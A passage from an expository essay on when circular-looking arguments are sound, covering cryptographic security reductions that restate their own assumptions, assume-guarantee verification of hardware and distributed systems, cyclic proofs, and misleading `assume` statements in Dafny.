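It is not obvious whether ExUnd begs the question. Rushby wrote in 2013 that the corresponding axiom in his own version came very close to assuming what he wanted to prove, and he sympathized with readers who would reject it. Someone might accept Greater1 as part of what "great" means but doubt that any being, even a conceivable one, has nothing greater than it. For that reader, ExUnd is as doubtful as the conclusion. Another reader might find ExUnd harmless, because it concerns only what we can conceive, and object to Greater1. At least with Rushby's added premise about greatness, each of the two premises is equivalent to the conclusion once the other is granted. Which one begs the question therefore depends on which one the reader already had reason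 to accept.

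## Cryptographic proofs whose assumption restates the scheme's security

Cryptographers also depend on premises they cannot prove, but unlike Anselm's readers, they can test a premise by attacking it for years. They need such premises because nobody can prove unconditionally that a public-key system is secure (Koblitz and Menezes, 2010, *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*). In a public-key system, the key that encrypts a message or checks a signature is public, and the key that decrypts or signs is secret. An unconditional security proof for such a system would also prove P ≠ NP, an open conjecture about the limits of computation. A security proof therefore shows that a scheme is secure *if* some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. The proof is circular when that problem is just the task of breaking the scheme under another name.

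### Turning an attacker into a problem solver

Most of the examples below use a group of prime order p, a set of p elements that we can multiply and divide, each of which is a power of a single element g. Computing gˣ from x is quick. Recovering x from gˣ is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it in a well-chosen large group. The Diffie–Hellman problem is to compute gˣʸ given only g, gˣ and gʸ.

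The ElGamal encryption scheme uses such a group. Alice keeps a number x secret and publishes Q = gˣ. To send her a group element M, Bob picks a random y and sends R = gʸ and C = M·Qʸ. Since Qʸ and Rˣ both equal gˣʸ, Alice computes Rˣ and divides C by it to recover M.

Suppose a program can recover M from Q, R and C. Koblitz and Menezes show how to use it to solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. Given Q = gˣ and R = gʸ, they pick a random group element T and run the program on the public key Q and the ciphertext (R, T). It returns T/gˣʸ, the message that encrypts to (R, T). Dividing T by this result gives gˣʸ.

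As a small example, take the powers of 2 modulo 23, which form a group of 11 elements. Let Q = 8, R = 9 and T = 6. The program returns 9, and 6/9 modulo 23 is 16. This is correct, since 8 = 2³, 9 = 2⁵ and 16 = 2¹⁵ modulo 23. The solver finds 16 without using the exponents 3 and 5.

This procedure is called a reduction. It proves that if the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, then nobody can recover ElGamal messages from the public key and the ciphertext alone. Mathematicians have studied the Diffie–Hellman problem for decades. A designer could instead have assumed that computing M from Q, R and C is hard. The reduction would then pass its input to the attacking program and return that program's output, and the theorem would be "if nobody can break the scheme, then nobody can break the scheme".

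Published proofs seldom assume a scheme's security openly. According to Koblitz and Menezes, designers often tailor a problem to their proof by removing the cryptographic vocabulary from the attack. Most signature schemes, for instance, first convert a message into a number called its hash value and never use the message again. If the proof also treats hash values as random numbers, a designer can replace the messages with random numbers, which makes the attack look like a problem in pure mathematics. The reduction is then a tautology, because the problem assumed to be hard is the attack itself.

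### Scheme A and the LRSW assumption

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the signer approved a message. Under the usual definition of security, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published in 1988, an attacker may choose messages and get genuine signatures on them. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. A scheme is unforgeable if every feasible attacker has a negligible probability of winning, which means that as the key length k grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/kⁿ for every fixed n.

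Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2005), in *Signature Schemes and Anonymous Credentials from Bilinear Maps*, the revised text of a 2004 conference paper, begin with a simple scheme that they call scheme A. It needs a group with a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements to an element of a second group in such a way that e(gˢ, gᵗ) = e(g, g)ˢᵗ. A pairing lets people test how hidden exponents multiply without learning them. The signer keeps two numbers x and y secret and publishes X = g^x and Y = g^y. To sign a message m, which is also a number, the signer picks a random group element a and outputs

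(a, a^y, a^(x+mxy))

Anyone can check a purported signature (a, b, c) with two equations:

e(g, b) = e(a, Y)  and  e(g, c) = e(X, a·b^m)

The scheme's security depends on the LRSW assumption, named after Lysyanskaya, Rivest, Sahai and Wolf. It concerns an oracle, a black box that holds x and y and answers each number m with a triple (a, a^y, a^(x+mxy)) for a fresh random a. Under the assumption, nobody can feasibly produce such a triple for a number they have not given to the oracle.

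| | Forging a signature in scheme A | Solving the LRSW problem |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | the group, X and Y | the group, X and Y |
| Available on request | (a, a^y, a^(x+mxy)) for any chosen message m | (a, a^y, a^(x+mxy)) for any chosen number m |
| Required output | a new m and a triple (a, b, c) that passes the two equations | a new m and a triple (a, b, c) with b = a^y and c = a^(x+mxy) |
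| Counts as secure or hard if | every feasible attacker has a negligible chance | every feasible solver has a negligible chance |

(The printed formula leaves X and Y out of the solver's input, but the reduction needs them, and the original version of 1999 supplies them.)

The two columns differ only in how they describe the winning triple, so little remains to prove. For the signing requests, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya remark that "the signer acts the same way as the oracle". A few lines of algebra then show that the two descriptions agree. If a = g^α, the first equation holds only if b = g^(αy) = a^y, and the second then holds only if c = g^(α(x+mxy)) = a^(x+mxy).

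The converse is even easier to prove, because any triple of the required form satisfies both equations. Anyone who can solve the LRSW problem can therefore forge signatures, so the assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. In Rushby's terms, it strictly begs the question. The proof does show that, with the pairing, the two public equations hold for exactly the triples the signer could have produced, but it gives no reason to think that producing them is hard for anyone else.

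The assumption matches the scheme so closely that both contain the same mistakes. As printed, neither excludes the group's identity element 1. The triple (1, 1, 1) has the required form for every m, since every power of 1 is 1, and it passes both equations, so anyone could sign any message. A signature on m = 0 can also be forged, because it has the form (a, a^y, a^x) and the public key supplies one such triple, (g, Y, X). The printed assumption is therefore false, which makes the theorem vacuous. Requiring a ≠ 1 and m ≠ 0 repairs both the assumption and the scheme. A reduction to a problem defined independently of the scheme, such as the Diffie–Hellman problem, would probably have exposed the error, because nobody could have turned (1, 1, 1) into a solution.

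The assumption is five years older than scheme A, but even in its original form it was close to a restatement of what it was there to support. Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues introduced it in *Pseudonym Systems* in 1999 as a new problem similar to Diffie–Hellman, and they did exclude both the identity and zero. They needed it for their own scheme, in which an organization issues anonymous credentials to users, such as a doctor's certificate of good health that the patient can show to an insurer under another name. The core of a credential for a user whose secret number is s consists of a, a^(sy) and a^(x+sxy), where x and y are the organization's secrets. This is exactly what the oracle in the 1999 version returns for the number s. (Its middle entry differs from scheme A's a^y, but anyone who knows s can convert one into the other, as long as s is not 0.)

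The assumption becomes more useful in the 2004 paper's next scheme. Scheme B signs a message m together with a random number r that hides it, and its public key has an extra element Z = g^z. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya split forgers into two types. The first type forges a signature on a pair (m, r) whose value g^m·Z^r differs from that of every pair signed before. This gives a scheme A forgery on the message m + rz. The second type repeats the value of an earlier pair (m′, r′). Then m + rz = m′ + r′z, so z = (m − m′)/(r′ − r), which solves a discrete logarithm problem. The proof therefore shows anyone who already trusts scheme A that scheme B is secure too, and scheme B's hidden messages make anonymous credentials possible.

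### ElGamal's security is also equivalent to its assumption

An attacker who cannot recover a whole message may still learn something about it. Under a stricter definition of security, the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one chosen at random, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. For ElGamal, this follows from the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH). Under DDH, nobody who sees gˣ, gʸ and a third element S can feasibly tell whether S is gˣʸ or a random element.

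Suppose an attacker can guess which of two messages was encrypted 60% of the time. To decide whether S is gˣʸ, we give the attacker gˣ as the public key, choose one of the attacker's two messages, M, at random, and return (gʸ, M·S) as the ciphertext. If S is gˣʸ, this is a genuine ciphertext and the attacker is right 60% of the time. If S is random, M·S is also random and contains no information about M, so the attacker is right 50% of the time. The attacker's success or failure is therefore evidence about S, and repeating the attack on many such problems would show the difference clearly.

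The reduction also works in reverse, so anyone who can solve the DDH problem can break ElGamal. They submit two random messages M₀ and M₁, receive a ciphertext (R, C), and test whether C/M₀ is the Diffie–Hellman element for Q and R. It is if C encrypts M₀, but if C encrypts M₁, then C/M₀ is gˣʸ multiplied by the random element M₁/M₀, which makes it random.

DDH is thus equivalent to ElGamal's security in this sense, just as LRSW is equivalent to scheme A's, and Rushby's strict test flags both. Cryptographers nevertheless treat DDH as a respectable assumption, for good reasons. It can be stated in one sentence that mentions no messages or keys, many other protocols rely on it, and people who have no interest in ElGamal attack it as a problem about groups. They have found that DDH is easy in groups with a pairing, such as those scheme A uses, because S = gˣʸ exactly when e(gˣ, gʸ) = e(g, S).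 Koblitz and Menezes wrote in 2010 that for all other groups, no known method of solving DDH is faster than computing discrete logarithms.

Logical equivalence alone does not make a premise circular. Evidence for either of two equivalent statements supports both, so circularity depends on whether anyone has tested either one. Someone could assess the evidence for DDH without knowing about ElGamal. In 1999, LRSW had little support beyond a theorem by its own inventors.

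Equivalence can even make a proof valuable. ElGamal as described here fails when an attacker can trick Alice into decrypting other ciphertexts. In Koblitz and Menezes's story, Cynthia intercepts Bob's ciphertext (R, C), which contains his bid for a job. She multiplies C by a random T, tells Alice that she has lost one of her own old messages, and asks Alice to decrypt (R, C·T). Alice's computer returns M·T, and Cynthia divides by T to recover Bob's message M. Cash, Kiltz and Shoup designed a variant that resists such tricks, but their proof assumed that an odd new problem, Twin Diffie–Hellman, is hard even for a solver who may consult an oracle.

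A further proof showed that the new problem is equivalent to the ordinary Diffie–Hellman problem. One direction is trivial. For the other, somebody who wants to use a Twin Diffie–Hellman solver on Q = gˣ has to answer the solver's oracle queries by checking, for given R′, S₁ and S₂, whether S₁ and S₂ are the Diffie–Hellman elements of R′ with the first and second public keys respectively. They choose random r and s and give the solver Q and gˢ/Qʳ as the two keys. They then answer "yes" if S₁ʳ·S₂ = R′ˢ. This test needs no secret and errs with a probability of only about 1/p. All the evidence for the old assumption therefore also supports the odd new one. Koblitz and Menezes think the scheme is worthwhile because of this equivalence.

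### Which new assumptions deserve trust

Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, write that newcomers expect security proofs to rest on a few natural, well-studied problems and instead find a "menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems". In another article, they also complain about the word "standard". Cryptographers call a proof "standard" when it does not treat hash values as random, even if the designers had to invent a new problem to avoid doing so. After a couple of papers have used a complicated problem, later papers may call the problem itself standard, and readers are likely to assume that it has withstood years of attack.

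In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007) designed a scheme in which several signers in turn produce a single fixed-length signature, even if each signs a different message. They proved it secure on the assumption that a modified LRSW problem is hard. In *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009) solved that problem in constant time, so longer keys would not have helped. They also showed that anyone could forge signatures on any messages. The designers later published a modified scheme.

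In their position paper *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015), Goldwasser and Kalai argue that a security proof is only as good as its assumption and that the field's credibility suffers without standards for assumptions. They propose a classification that builds on Moni Naor's 2003 work, guided by the principle of relying on hardness assumptions that are independent of the cryptographic constructions. They object in particular to recent assumptions that are hard to separate from the schemes that use them. DDH satisfies this principle despite its equivalence to ElGamal's security, whereas LRSW, at least as a premise for scheme A, does not. The principle is therefore a better guide to circularity than the strict test. But it does not measure how likely an assumption is to be true, since there is as little evidence for the hardness of a newly invented independent problem as for that of one tailored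 to a scheme.

Defenders of the new assumptions see their variety as an advantage. In a 2008 paper that Koblitz and Menezes quote, Xavier Boyen argued that pairings have a richer structure than older groups and so naturally give rise to dozens of plausible assumptions, each suited to particular constructions. Goldwasser and Kalai object to something close to this, namely assumptions that suit only one construction. The defence therefore depends on whether the assumptions have other support, and designers usually offer a proof in the generic group model.

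In this model, an algorithm can multiply group elements and test whether two are equal, and in the version for pairing-based schemes it can also compute pairings. It cannot use how a particular group represents its elements. *Pseudonym Systems* proves that the LRSW problem is hard in this model. If an algorithm takes T steps in a group of prime order p, the chance that two of the elements it computes are unexpectedly equal is at most about T²/p. If no such coincidence occurs, its chance of finding a valid answer is only about 1/p. For p near 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁸⁰ steps, the bound on the chance of a coincidence is 2⁻⁹⁶, ignoring constant factors.

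This is real evidence, and it doesn't assume that any scheme is secure, but it is limited. The 1999 paper claims only strong evidence that *some* groups exist in which the problem is hard, since a particular group may have weaknesses that generic algorithms cannot use. The theorem also concerns algorithms without a pairing. Scheme A needs a pairing to verify signatures, so the theorem does not cover the groups in which Camenisch and Lysyanskaya applied the assumption. Because forging in scheme A is the same task as solving the LRSW problem, a generic proof that covered those groups would support the scheme directly, and the reduction would add nothing.

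A generic proof and public attacks can work together, as they did for the Strong Diffie–Hellman problem, on which Boneh and Boyen based a signature scheme. Given the powers g, g^x, g^(x²) and so on up to g^(x^ℓ), the solver must find an element h and a number c with h^(x+c) = g. Because the problem was new, Boneh and Boyen proved that a generic algorithm needs roughly √(p/ℓ) steps to solve it in a group of order p. The corresponding bound for the ordinary Diffie–Hellman problem is √p, and the missing factor √ℓ at first seemed to be an artefact of the proof, so people expected more security than had been proved. In 2006, Jung Hee Cheon showed that the loss was real. If p − 1 has a suitable divisor, his attack takes only about as many steps as the lower bound, which can be as few as p^(1/3). For a 256-bit p, that means about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and designers would need a 384-bit p to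 restore the margin.

### A sound reduction from a false assumption

SIDH, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel, had received much more scrutiny, but its assumption still failed. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for Diffie–Hellman that might withstand quantum computers, which could compute discrete logarithms quickly. Both parties start from the same elliptic curve, a curve whose points form a group. Each applies a secret isogeny, a map to another elliptic curve that respects the group structure, and publishes the resulting curve. To arrive at a common curve, each must also publish where the secret isogeny sends two agreed points.

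Jao and De Feo's security proof for SIDH used an assumption modelled on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption. The assumption is that nobody who has seen both parties' published data can feasibly distinguish their shared curve from another one. This comes close to saying that an eavesdropper cannot recognise the shared key, but cryptographers had independent reason to believe it because they had tried for years to compute the secret isogenies and failed. In 2017, Christophe Petit used the published points to attack variants with unusual parameters, but not those proposed for use. In July 2022, the US standards institute NIST advanced SIKE, an encryption scheme based on SIDH, to the fourth round of its selection of quantum-resistant standards.

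Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key for SIKE's smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on a single processor core. They combined the published points with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 for other purposes. The attack exposed no mistake in the reduction, which still proves that the key exchange is secure if the decisional problem is hard. But the problem is easy, so the proof no longer gives any reason to believe the key exchange is secure.

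A failed assumption does not always break the scheme that relies on it. For example, solving the Strong Diffie–Hellman problem does not immediately let an attacker forge Boneh and Boyen's signatures, and the forgery that Jao and Yoshida later derived from Cheon's attack takes about p^(2/5) steps under certain conditions. The attack on SIDH, however, directly recovers the secret key. A precisely stated assumption helps people work out which other schemes an attack affects. The SIDH attack needs the images of the two agreed points, and it does not solve the more basic problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves. It therefore does not apply to CSIDH, another isogeny-based key exchange, which never publishes such images.

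## Why components may soundly assume each other's correctness

The security proof for scheme A gives no support to its conclusion because its assumption restates that conclusion in different words. Assume-guarantee reasoning is sound under the right conditions, even though it also looks circular. Engineers who verify chips and distributed programs often use it. They prove component A correct on the assumption that component B behaves, prove B correct on the assumption that A behaves, and conclude that both behave.

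Engineers use circular verification to avoid examining a whole system at once. A model checker is a program that verifies a design by exploring every state the design can reach. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have up to 10³⁰ combined states. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) describes this "state explosion" as the main limitation on model checking in practice. Checking one component at a time avoids the explosion. But few components work correctly regardless of what the others do, so each proof has to assume something about the other components.

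### Two counters that never pass 10

Suppose component A holds a counter x and component B holds a counter y, both starting at 0. At each step, A reads the value y had one step earlier. If that value is exactly 10, A sets x to 0. Otherwise, A sets x to that value plus 1. B does the same with the earlier value of x. Both counters therefore count from 0 to 10, then return to 0.

We want to prove that neither counter ever exceeds 10. Nobody can prove this of A alone, because if y were ever 11, A would set x to 12. A's code does give a conditional guarantee, where x(t) is the value of x at step t:

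A: if y was at most 10 at every step up to t, then x(t+1) ≤ 10.

This holds because when y is below 10, x becomes at most 10, and when y is 10, x becomes 0. B's code gives the same guarantee with x and y exchanged. Let S(t) be the statement that both counters were at most 10 at every step from 0 to t.

- S(0) is true, because both counters start at 0.
- Suppose S(t) is true. Then y has kept to the limit up to t, so A's guarantee gives x(t+1) ≤ 10. Since x has kept to the limit too, B's guarantee gives y(t+1) ≤ 10. Hence S(t+1) is true.

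S(t) is true for every t by induction, and neither assumption remains unproved. No claim supports itself, because the claim about x at step 5 depends on claims about y up to step 4, which depend on claims about x up to step 3, and so on down to step 0, where the claims follow from the starting values.

The starting values are essential. If both counters started at 11, they would increase for ever, yet A and B would both satisfy their guarantees, because neither guarantee applies once the other counter has passed 10.

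The one-step delay is also essential. Suppose the conditions "x is 1 if y is 1" and "y is 1 if x is 1" both apply at the same moment. Both hold when x and y are 0, so they don't imply that x and y are 1. Chaining them together yields only "if x is 1, then x is 1", which, like the axiom version of the pump proof, establishes nothing. The proof about the counters would fail in the same way if A guaranteed only that x(t) ≤ 10 when y(t) ≤ 10, and B guaranteed only the reverse. Both counters could then start at 0 and jump to 400 at step 1 without violating either condition.

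The sound version passes Rushby's strict test because its conclusion does not imply A's whole guarantee. If x never exceeds 10 in a particular run, then it doesn't exceed 10 in that run when y has met A's assumption, so the conclusion implies the guarantee for that run. But the guarantee covers every sequence of values that y might take, including sequences that B never produces. An engineer can also establish the guarantee by reading A's code without looking at B, so it has independent support.

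### Which component fails first

Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) credits assume-guarantee reasoning to Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy in 1981 and to C. B. Jones in 1983. The induction can count messages sent instead of clock ticks, as it does for message-passing networks in Misra, Chandy and Smith's *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982).

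In 1993, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport proposed a general Composition Principle in *Composing Specifications*. Suppose that every component meets its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and that the components' guarantees, together with good behaviour by the outside world, imply all those assumptions. The principle then lets us conclude that the whole system meets its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport acknowledged that this reasoning is circular and not always valid.

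A plain implication about the whole run is too weak to express a conditional guarantee. Suppose A's specification is "if y always stays within the limit, then x always does", and B's is the same with x and y swapped. If x jumps to 50 at step 3 and y jumps to 50 at step 7, both implications are true because neither variable always stayed within the limit. Both components therefore meet their specifications even though both have broken the limit.

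*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) therefore uses a stronger condition, under which a component's guarantee may become false only after its assumption has become false. Abadi and Lamport later summarized this as requiring the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. A now violates its specification at step 3, because y had not broken the limit before then. If each component meets this condition, neither can break the limit first, and they cannot both break it at the same step.

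### Guarantees that something will eventually happen

This argument works only if there is a first moment at which a guarantee fails, and some guarantees have no such moment. In Abadi and Lamport's example, one process repeatedly copies d into c and another repeatedly copies c into d, with both variables starting at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, because the first process to change its variable would break its guarantee before the other had broken its own.

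The same processes also guarantee that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually does, and vice versa. But both variables can stay at 0 forever without either process breaking its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport call these failures "sins of omission", which do not occur at any particular instant. After a million steps with c at 0, c could still become 1 at the next step, so the guarantee that it eventually will has not been broken.

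A safety property is one that can fail only by being violated at some instant, while a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), Stark had a rule for liveness properties without circular dependencies, and McMillan then introduced a rule that allows circular dependencies among them.

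### McMillan's rule

Circular liveness arguments are hard to avoid in some real designs. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999) gives the example of a processor that executes instructions out of order using Tomasulo's algorithm. Each instruction waits in a slot, called a reservation station, until its operands (the values it works on) arrive. An operand may be the result of another waiting instruction. To prove that operands eventually arrive, we have to assume that instructions eventually produce results, and to prove that instructions produce results, we have to assume that their operands arrive.

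McMillan's solution is to state each property as a claim about every time t, such as "if an instruction is waiting at time t, its operands eventually arrive". The claim for time 5 may concern an event at time 5,000, but it is still the claim for time 5, so the claims come in an order. For two such properties P and Q, the rule requires two proofs:

- P holds at time t if Q held at every time up to t − 1.
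- Q holds at time t if P held at every time up to t − 1.

One proof shows that P holds at any time if Q held at every earlier time, and the other shows the same for Q, given P. If P or Q ever failed, there would be an earliest time at which one of them did. Both would have held at every time before that, so one of the two proofs would be wrong. In temporal logic, the property shown by the first proof is ¬(Q U ¬P), where U means "until". The formula excludes any run in which Q holds until P fails, and a model checker can test it on one component at a time.

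In the processor, an instruction that produces an operand always enters at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. The proof about operands at time t can therefore assume the claim about results only up to t − 1. The proof about results assumes the claim about operands up to time t, with no delay, which is allowed because McMillan's method needs only one delay in each loop. His tool, SMV, reduced the argument to five checks, which took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II and covered any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. The proof still assumes that the circuits controlling access to shared parts of the processor allocate it fairly among waiting instructions.

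McMillan's rule does not make every circular liveness argument succeed. Rushby describes one process that waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1, and another that waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. If both variables start at 0, both processes wait forever. The proof fails at time 0 because there is no earlier time to make assumptions about. We would have to show that the first process eventually sets x to 1 whatever happens to y, but it sets x only after y becomes 1.

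Rushby wanted the rule for the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers must keep their clocks synchronized and agree on which of them belong to the group, and each task depends on the other. But synchronization in round t depends on group membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronization in round t − 2. Rushby and his colleagues proved the two-component rule sound in PVS, by an induction over time much like the one for the counters.

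Namjoshi and Trefler found that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true properties of simple systems, and they devised a circular rule that can. They also showed that, at least for properties in the temporal logic they studied, a proof by a circular rule can easily be converted into one by a non-circular rule, and vice versa. Circular reasoning is therefore a convenient way to organize such proofs.

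### Loops inside a proof

Logicians have studied the same problem in proofs unrelated to machines. A cyclic proof can justify a line by pointing back to an identical line elsewhere in the proof, which makes the proof a graph with loops. *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs* (Berardi and de' Liguoro, 2026) gives an example about even and odd numbers. By definition, 0 is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and the successor of an even number is odd. The task is to prove that anything even or odd is a natural number, given that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is also a natural number.

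Suppose x is even. We want to show that x is a natural number. If x is 0, we are done. Otherwise x is the successor of some odd y, and it is enough to show that y is a natural number, which is the claim for odd numbers. To prove that claim, suppose x is odd. Then x is the successor of some even y, and it is enough to show that y is a natural number. This is the claim for even numbers, so the proof ends by referring back to its first line.

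This is legitimate because the number gets smaller at each step. Without that decrease, a circular argument can "prove" that 0 = 1. Swapping sides reduces the task to proving 1 = 0, and swapping again reduces it to proving 0 = 1, which is the line we started from. Each inference is correct, but nothing gets smaller and the conclusion is false. Leigh and Wehr (2025), in *Unravelling Cyclic First-Order Arithmetic*, call a looped derivation a "pre-proof" until it passes a further test, the global trace condition. In their system of arithmetic, this condition requires that along every infinite path through the graph, some variable decreases infinitely often and never increases.

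Their argument that this suffices is by contradiction. Suppose a proof passed the test but its conclusion were false for some choice of numbers. Every rule is sound, so one of the lines used to derive the conclusion must also be false, then one of the lines used to derive that line, and so on around the loops forever. Along this path some natural number would decrease infinitely often, which is impossible. Fermat used the same idea, called infinite descent. Leigh and Wehr also show that cyclic proofs and ordinary proofs by induction yield the same theorems of arithmetic, although turning a cyclic proof into an ordinary one takes considerable work.

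For proofs about programs, the condition depends on what we want to prove. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) treats two kinds of claim. A proof that a program gives the right answer *if* it stops only needs every infinite path in the proof to execute program steps infinitely often. This is enough because a run that stops has finitely many steps, and each trip around the proof's loop leaves fewer steps to run. A proof that the program also stops can't assume that the run is finite, so it needs a separate quantity that keeps decreasing.

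A computer can check these conditions, though some take more computation than others. Berardi and de' Liguoro relate the global trace condition to a test for program termination that is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Circular (Yet Sound) Proofs* (Atserias and Lauria, 2018) gives a condition for propositional logic that linear programming can check efficiently. The condition holds if we can assign each inference a number of uses so that the proof derives every intermediate formula at least as often as it uses it, and derives the conclusion more often than it uses it. The loop between 0 = 1 and 1 = 0 fails this test. Each equation is derived only from the other, so deriving 0 = 1 more often than we use it would require using 1 = 0 more often than we derive it.

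### Telling a sound loop from a circular premise

Circular reasoning is sound when each step relies on an earlier or smaller instance of the claim, the chain of instances must end, and the base case has been proved outright. Logicians call an order well-founded if it has no endless descent, as with the whole numbers from 0 up. If time had no first step, it would not be well-founded, and two components whose counters had always stood at 400 would satisfy both guarantees in the example with the counters, because at every step each one's assumption about the other would already have failed.

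The order can be based on something other than time. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs make progress, gives each obligation a layer. A waiting thread may rely on another thread to fulfil an obligation only if that obligation has a strictly lower layer than every obligation the waiting thread may hold. If two threads wait for each other, each one's obligation would need a lower layer than the other's, so the proof fails. When the order is based on time, the assumptions themselves can include time, as in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which presents a method for checking computer networks. Users of this method do not have to choose a fixed order among the components.

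A reviewer who finds two components assuming each other's correctness can ask:

- At which step, or for which instance, does each proof use the other component's guarantee?
- What gets earlier or smaller on each trip around the loop, and why can't it do so for ever?
- Who proved the first case, and did that proof use either guarantee?
- Does the system as built have the delay that the proof relies on?

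Suppose one team proves a drug pump safe by assuming that a separate monitor measures the dose correctly, and another team proves the monitor correct by assuming that the pump works. Without more detail, the two proofs show only that both devices work or neither does. But if the pump uses the monitor's reading from the previous cycle, and the monitor's accuracy in each cycle depends only on the pump's behaviour in earlier cycles, induction over the cycles can prove both correct once someone has established that the first reading is correct. A self-test at power-on could establish this, unless it relies on the monitor to measure the dose.

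## Program and hardware checks that pass because of what they assume

The two proofs about the pump and its monitor rest on so few assumptions that a reviewer can question each one. A large verified program may contain hundreds, scattered across its files, and the checking tool usually reports success without listing them. Engineers have therefore built automatic tests for suspicious assumptions. These tests are good at finding assumptions that contradict one another, but less good at finding one that restates the property to be proved.

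### Assume and assert

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification before anyone runs it. Two of its statements look alike but have opposite effects. With `assert P`, the verifier has to prove that P is true at that point in the program. With `assume P`, it takes P as true without proof. The following controller for the drug pump has three lines of code and sends every request straight to the motor:

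```dafny
method Give(request: nat) returns (dose: nat) {
  dose := request;
  assume {:axiom} dose <= 10;
  assert dose <= 10;
}
```

A request for 25 units gives a dose of 25, yet Dafny verifies the program. A verifier of this kind works backwards from the last line and computes what must be true at the start for every assertion to succeed. Suppose Q is the condition required after a statement. By the standard rules, which Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, adapt for their own purposes, the condition required before it is

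- for `assert P`: P ∧ Q
- for `assume P`: P → Q

An assertion adds something to prove, and an assumption reduces what is left to prove. For the three lines above, the result is

request ≤ 10 → request ≤ 10

This is true for every request, including 25, and it is the same empty implication that the axiom version of the pump proof established.

In the second program, the assumptions contradict each other:

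```dafny
method Give(request: nat) returns (dose: nat) {
  dose := request;
  assume {:axiom} request < 20;
  assume {:axiom} request > 30;
  assert dose <= 10;
}
```

This could happen if one developer wrote the range for a children's ward, another wrote the range for an adult ward, and both lines stayed in the file. No request is both below 20 and above 30, so the two lines together imply any statement, as the contradictory pump axioms did. Dafny would still accept the last line if it asserted that the dose is 400.

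An `assume` statement has legitimate uses. The Dafny reference manual describes it mainly as a temporary device. A developer assumes a fact to get on with another part of the proof, and later changes `assume` to `assert`. The verifier warns about each `assume` until someone adds the label `{:axiom}`, and whoever adds it takes responsibility for the statement's truth. The programming language Ada has an `Assume` for facts that can never be proved from the program. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* gives the example of code that needs a certain number type to be at least 64 bits wide. Someone has to establish that width by looking outside the program, so the assumption has support that is independent of the proof.

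An assumption that seems likely to be true is more dangerous. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, a tutorial page for a Java verifier, includes a method that searches an array for a 0 and returns its position. The tutorial has not yet covered how to reason about loops, so the example assumes a condition that ought to hold after the search, and the verifier accepts the method. But the verified claim is false, because an empty array contains no 0.

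A program can contain assumptions other than `assume` statements. A Dafny method can have a precondition, marked `requires`, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`. The precondition is a hypothesis that the method's own code may rely on and every caller has to prove. The method's code has to satisfy the postcondition, which callers may then rely on. If the method has no code yet, callers can still rely on the postcondition even though it hasn't been proved. According to the manual, the verifier silently accepts a lemma that has no proof, though the compiler flags it unless it is marked `{:axiom}`. The command `dafny audit` lists a program's unproved assumptions, much as an axiom report does for a theorem.

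A method declared without code can also hide a contradiction. In an example from Dafny (2023), the method `Find` is specified to search part of a list and return a position strictly between `start` and `end`. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no code could meet this specification when a caller passes those values. After such a call, Dafny can prove that a search for 43 in the list [42, 43] found 42.

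Developers can also test an assumption while the program runs. The verifier treats Dafny's `expect P` exactly like `assume P`, but the compiled program halts if P is false. The manual suggests writing `assert P` and then `expect P` to catch compiler bugs, because the first line proves that P always holds and the second checks it in the compiled program. If `expect P` comes first, the verifier uses it to prove `assert P`, and the proof is circular.

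### Requests that never arrive

Model checkers, which explore every state a circuit can reach, raise the same problem in hardware design. *FVEval* (2024) describes how engineers use them by writing assumptions, which restrict the circuit's inputs, and assertions, which define how it should behave. If an assertion fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Unlike a simulation, which covers only the inputs somebody chose to try, a model checker covers every input except those the assumptions exclude.

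Consider a memory controller with three signals, each either 0 or 1. A processor sets `request` to 1 when it wants data, but `request` starts at 0 and stays there for as long as `reset` is 1. The signal `ack`, for "acknowledge", also starts at 0, and at each step it takes the value that `request` had one step earlier. The requirement is that every request is eventually acknowledged:

G (request → F ack)

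G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step".

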